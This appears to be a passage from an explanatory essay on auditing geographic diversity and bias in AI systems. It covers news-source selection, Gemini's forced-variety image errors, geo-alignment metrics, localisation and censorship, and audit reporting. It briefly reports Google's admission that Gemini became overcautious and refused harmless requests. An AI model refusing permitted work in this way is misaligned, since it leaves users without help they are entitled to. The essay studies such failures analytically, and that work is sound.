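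All four models are now old. The comparison between GPT-4o-mini and the search engines also isn't quite equal, because the researchers could see only the sources GPT-4o-mini cited but counted the first ten results for search engines. They didn't check whether the answers were accurate. There is no obvious standard for how much of the news should be domestic, though Kerche and colleagues say the ideal is neither all local nor all international. The domestic share was generally higher in countries with more registered websites, so a search for news about Haiti may have fewer local outlets to draw on.

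An evaluator could change one thing at a time here too, by giving several models the same list of search results and recording which results each one uses. If the models leave out local outlets that are on the list, the problem is in how they select sources, but if the list has hardly any local outlets, the problem is in the search. Companies reveal little about these steps, though this may change in Europe. In August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives approved researchers a right to request data on risks such as threats to media pluralism.

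A developer could also require a minimum share of local outlets. But in a country where the government controls most of the press, that rule would mainly promote the government's version of events.

### Forced variety

A developer can also instruct or train a model to produce more varied outputs without changing what it has encoded about the world. Google tried this in early 2024 with the image generator in its Gemini app. Users found that it drew historical figures as the wrong race, and Janowicz and colleagues mention pictures of Black, Asian and female Nazi soldiers. Google stopped the app from generating images of people about three weeks after launch. Critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

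Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that Google had wanted requests for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, but its tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

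Gemini's errors were about race and sex, but forced geographic variety could fail in the same way. An evaluator who tested only requests that leave the details open, such as "draw a house", would have seen Gemini's variety as an improvement. Evaluators therefore need to measure variety on open requests and accuracy on specific ones, such as "draw a house in Vienna in 1900".

A skew that a developer has removed from one task can also come back in another. Janowicz and colleagues had GPT-4o invent realistic residents of greater Los Angeles, then asked it in new sessions which of them had a criminal record, saying this was for a crime story. White people made up 27% of the invented residents but less than 6% of those chosen. The researchers don't treat this as evidence of racial bias, because they didn't control for factors such as age. Someone who checked only the list of residents would have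 missed the shift.

### Adapting answers to place

Some questions need different answers in different places. In *Whose Truth?*, Janowicz and colleagues call a system geo-aligned if, for every question q and every geographic context g:

D(L(·|q, g), S(·|q, g)) < ε

The context g is a place and a time. L is the distribution of locally appropriate answers, S is the distribution of the system's answers, D measures the difference between them, and ε is the largest acceptable difference.

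Their example is whether someone in the United States can buy the cold medicine pseudoephedrine over the counter. They suppose that 80% of appropriate answers would be "with an ID", 15% would be that it requires a prescription, and 5% would be a warning about doping rules in sport. If a system answers "with an ID" 99.8% of the time and gives each of the other answers 0.1% of the time, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.77. If it gives the three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, in the same order, the divergence is 0.03.

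The proposal builds on pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI systems reflect people's differing values. Its three approaches are giving all the reasonable answers, answering from a perspective that someone specifies, and matching the mix of views in a chosen population. Each requires someone to identify the reasonable views. Janowicz and colleagues think geography can help, because nearby places often have similar laws and customs, and a country's rules usually apply in its regions. A model with little data about a place could therefore infer what is appropriate there from what is appropriate around it.

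Inferring from neighbouring places should work better for customs than for laws, which can change abruptly at a border. Oregon and Mississippi are far apart, yet both required a prescription for pseudoephedrine until 2022. Looking up the current law is safer than inferring it, and Janowicz and colleagues suggest retrieval for contexts that change. Adapting to place also requires knowing where the user is, which reduces the user's privacy.

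The more serious difficulty is deciding what belongs in L. Google Maps draws some borders differently depending on where the user is, and Janowicz and colleagues argue that a system can't make statements about Kashmir without knowing the user's origin and location. But suppose a chatbot gave Indian users only India's position on Kashmir and Pakistani users only Pakistan's. If "locally appropriate" means what most people or the government in each country accept, this chatbot would be perfectly geo-aligned, even though neither group would learn from it that the other side disagrees. In their 2026 paper, Janowicz and colleagues warn of a fine line between "contextual sensitivity and political influence or even censorship".

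OpenAI has begun to set limits on this kind of adaptation. Its *Our approach to localization* describes pilot projects with several countries and says that the rules in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, apply everywhere. Under the *Model Spec* (2025), localisation in products such as ChatGPT may not override any principle above the level of a "guideline", except where this "relates to legal compliance". Censorship usually takes the form of a law, so this exception covers the cases that matter most. In those cases, users must rely on OpenAI's commitment to be transparent when local laws significantly change how a model behaves.

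Outsiders can check this by asking the same questions from several countries and comparing the answers. Answers about what is legal can reasonably differ, but if answers about past events differ, the developer should have to explain why. On disputed borders, a chatbot can tell everyone about the dispute and then say which border the user's government recognises.

### What an audit report should state

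Details that reports often leave out, such as whose labels count as correct, can change a test's result. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a test of how well systems find personal information in texts in six languages. They treated two annotators' work as the output of two systems and scored the same work twice, first against the test's official labels and then against labels from expert reviewers. One annotator's score fell from 91.6 to 86.7 and the other's from 88.8 to 86.8. In Hindi, the annotator who scored higher against the official labels scored lower against the expert labels, though the difference under the expert labels was not statistically significant.

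The cause was an undocumented rule. When the annotators disagreed and nobody reviewed their labels, the official labels almost always matched the first annotator's. Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored only human work, so it is unclear how much the choice of labels would change models' scores.

A report on a model's geographic diversity should therefore state:

- The reference distribution, the reason for choosing it and the results under the main alternatives.
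- The geographic units, and how the results change with different ones.
- The categories, whose definitions they follow and how the evaluators settled disagreements over labels.
- The exact prompts and their languages, the model version, the temperature, whether web search was on and what the system knew about the user's location.
- The number of test items and repeated sessions for each place, including any answers that the evaluators left out.
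- The uncertainty of each result and, for claims about causes, the order in which the evaluators made the changes.
- The people the evaluators consulted in each place, how they chose them and what they changed as a result.

*GENDIS* (2026), a study of how YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria discuss gender, gives a good example of the last item. Its researchers, who work mainly in Europe and the United States, explain that they relied on reviewers and annotators in the three countries to interpret the comments. They acknowledge that such small panels can't fully represent a country.
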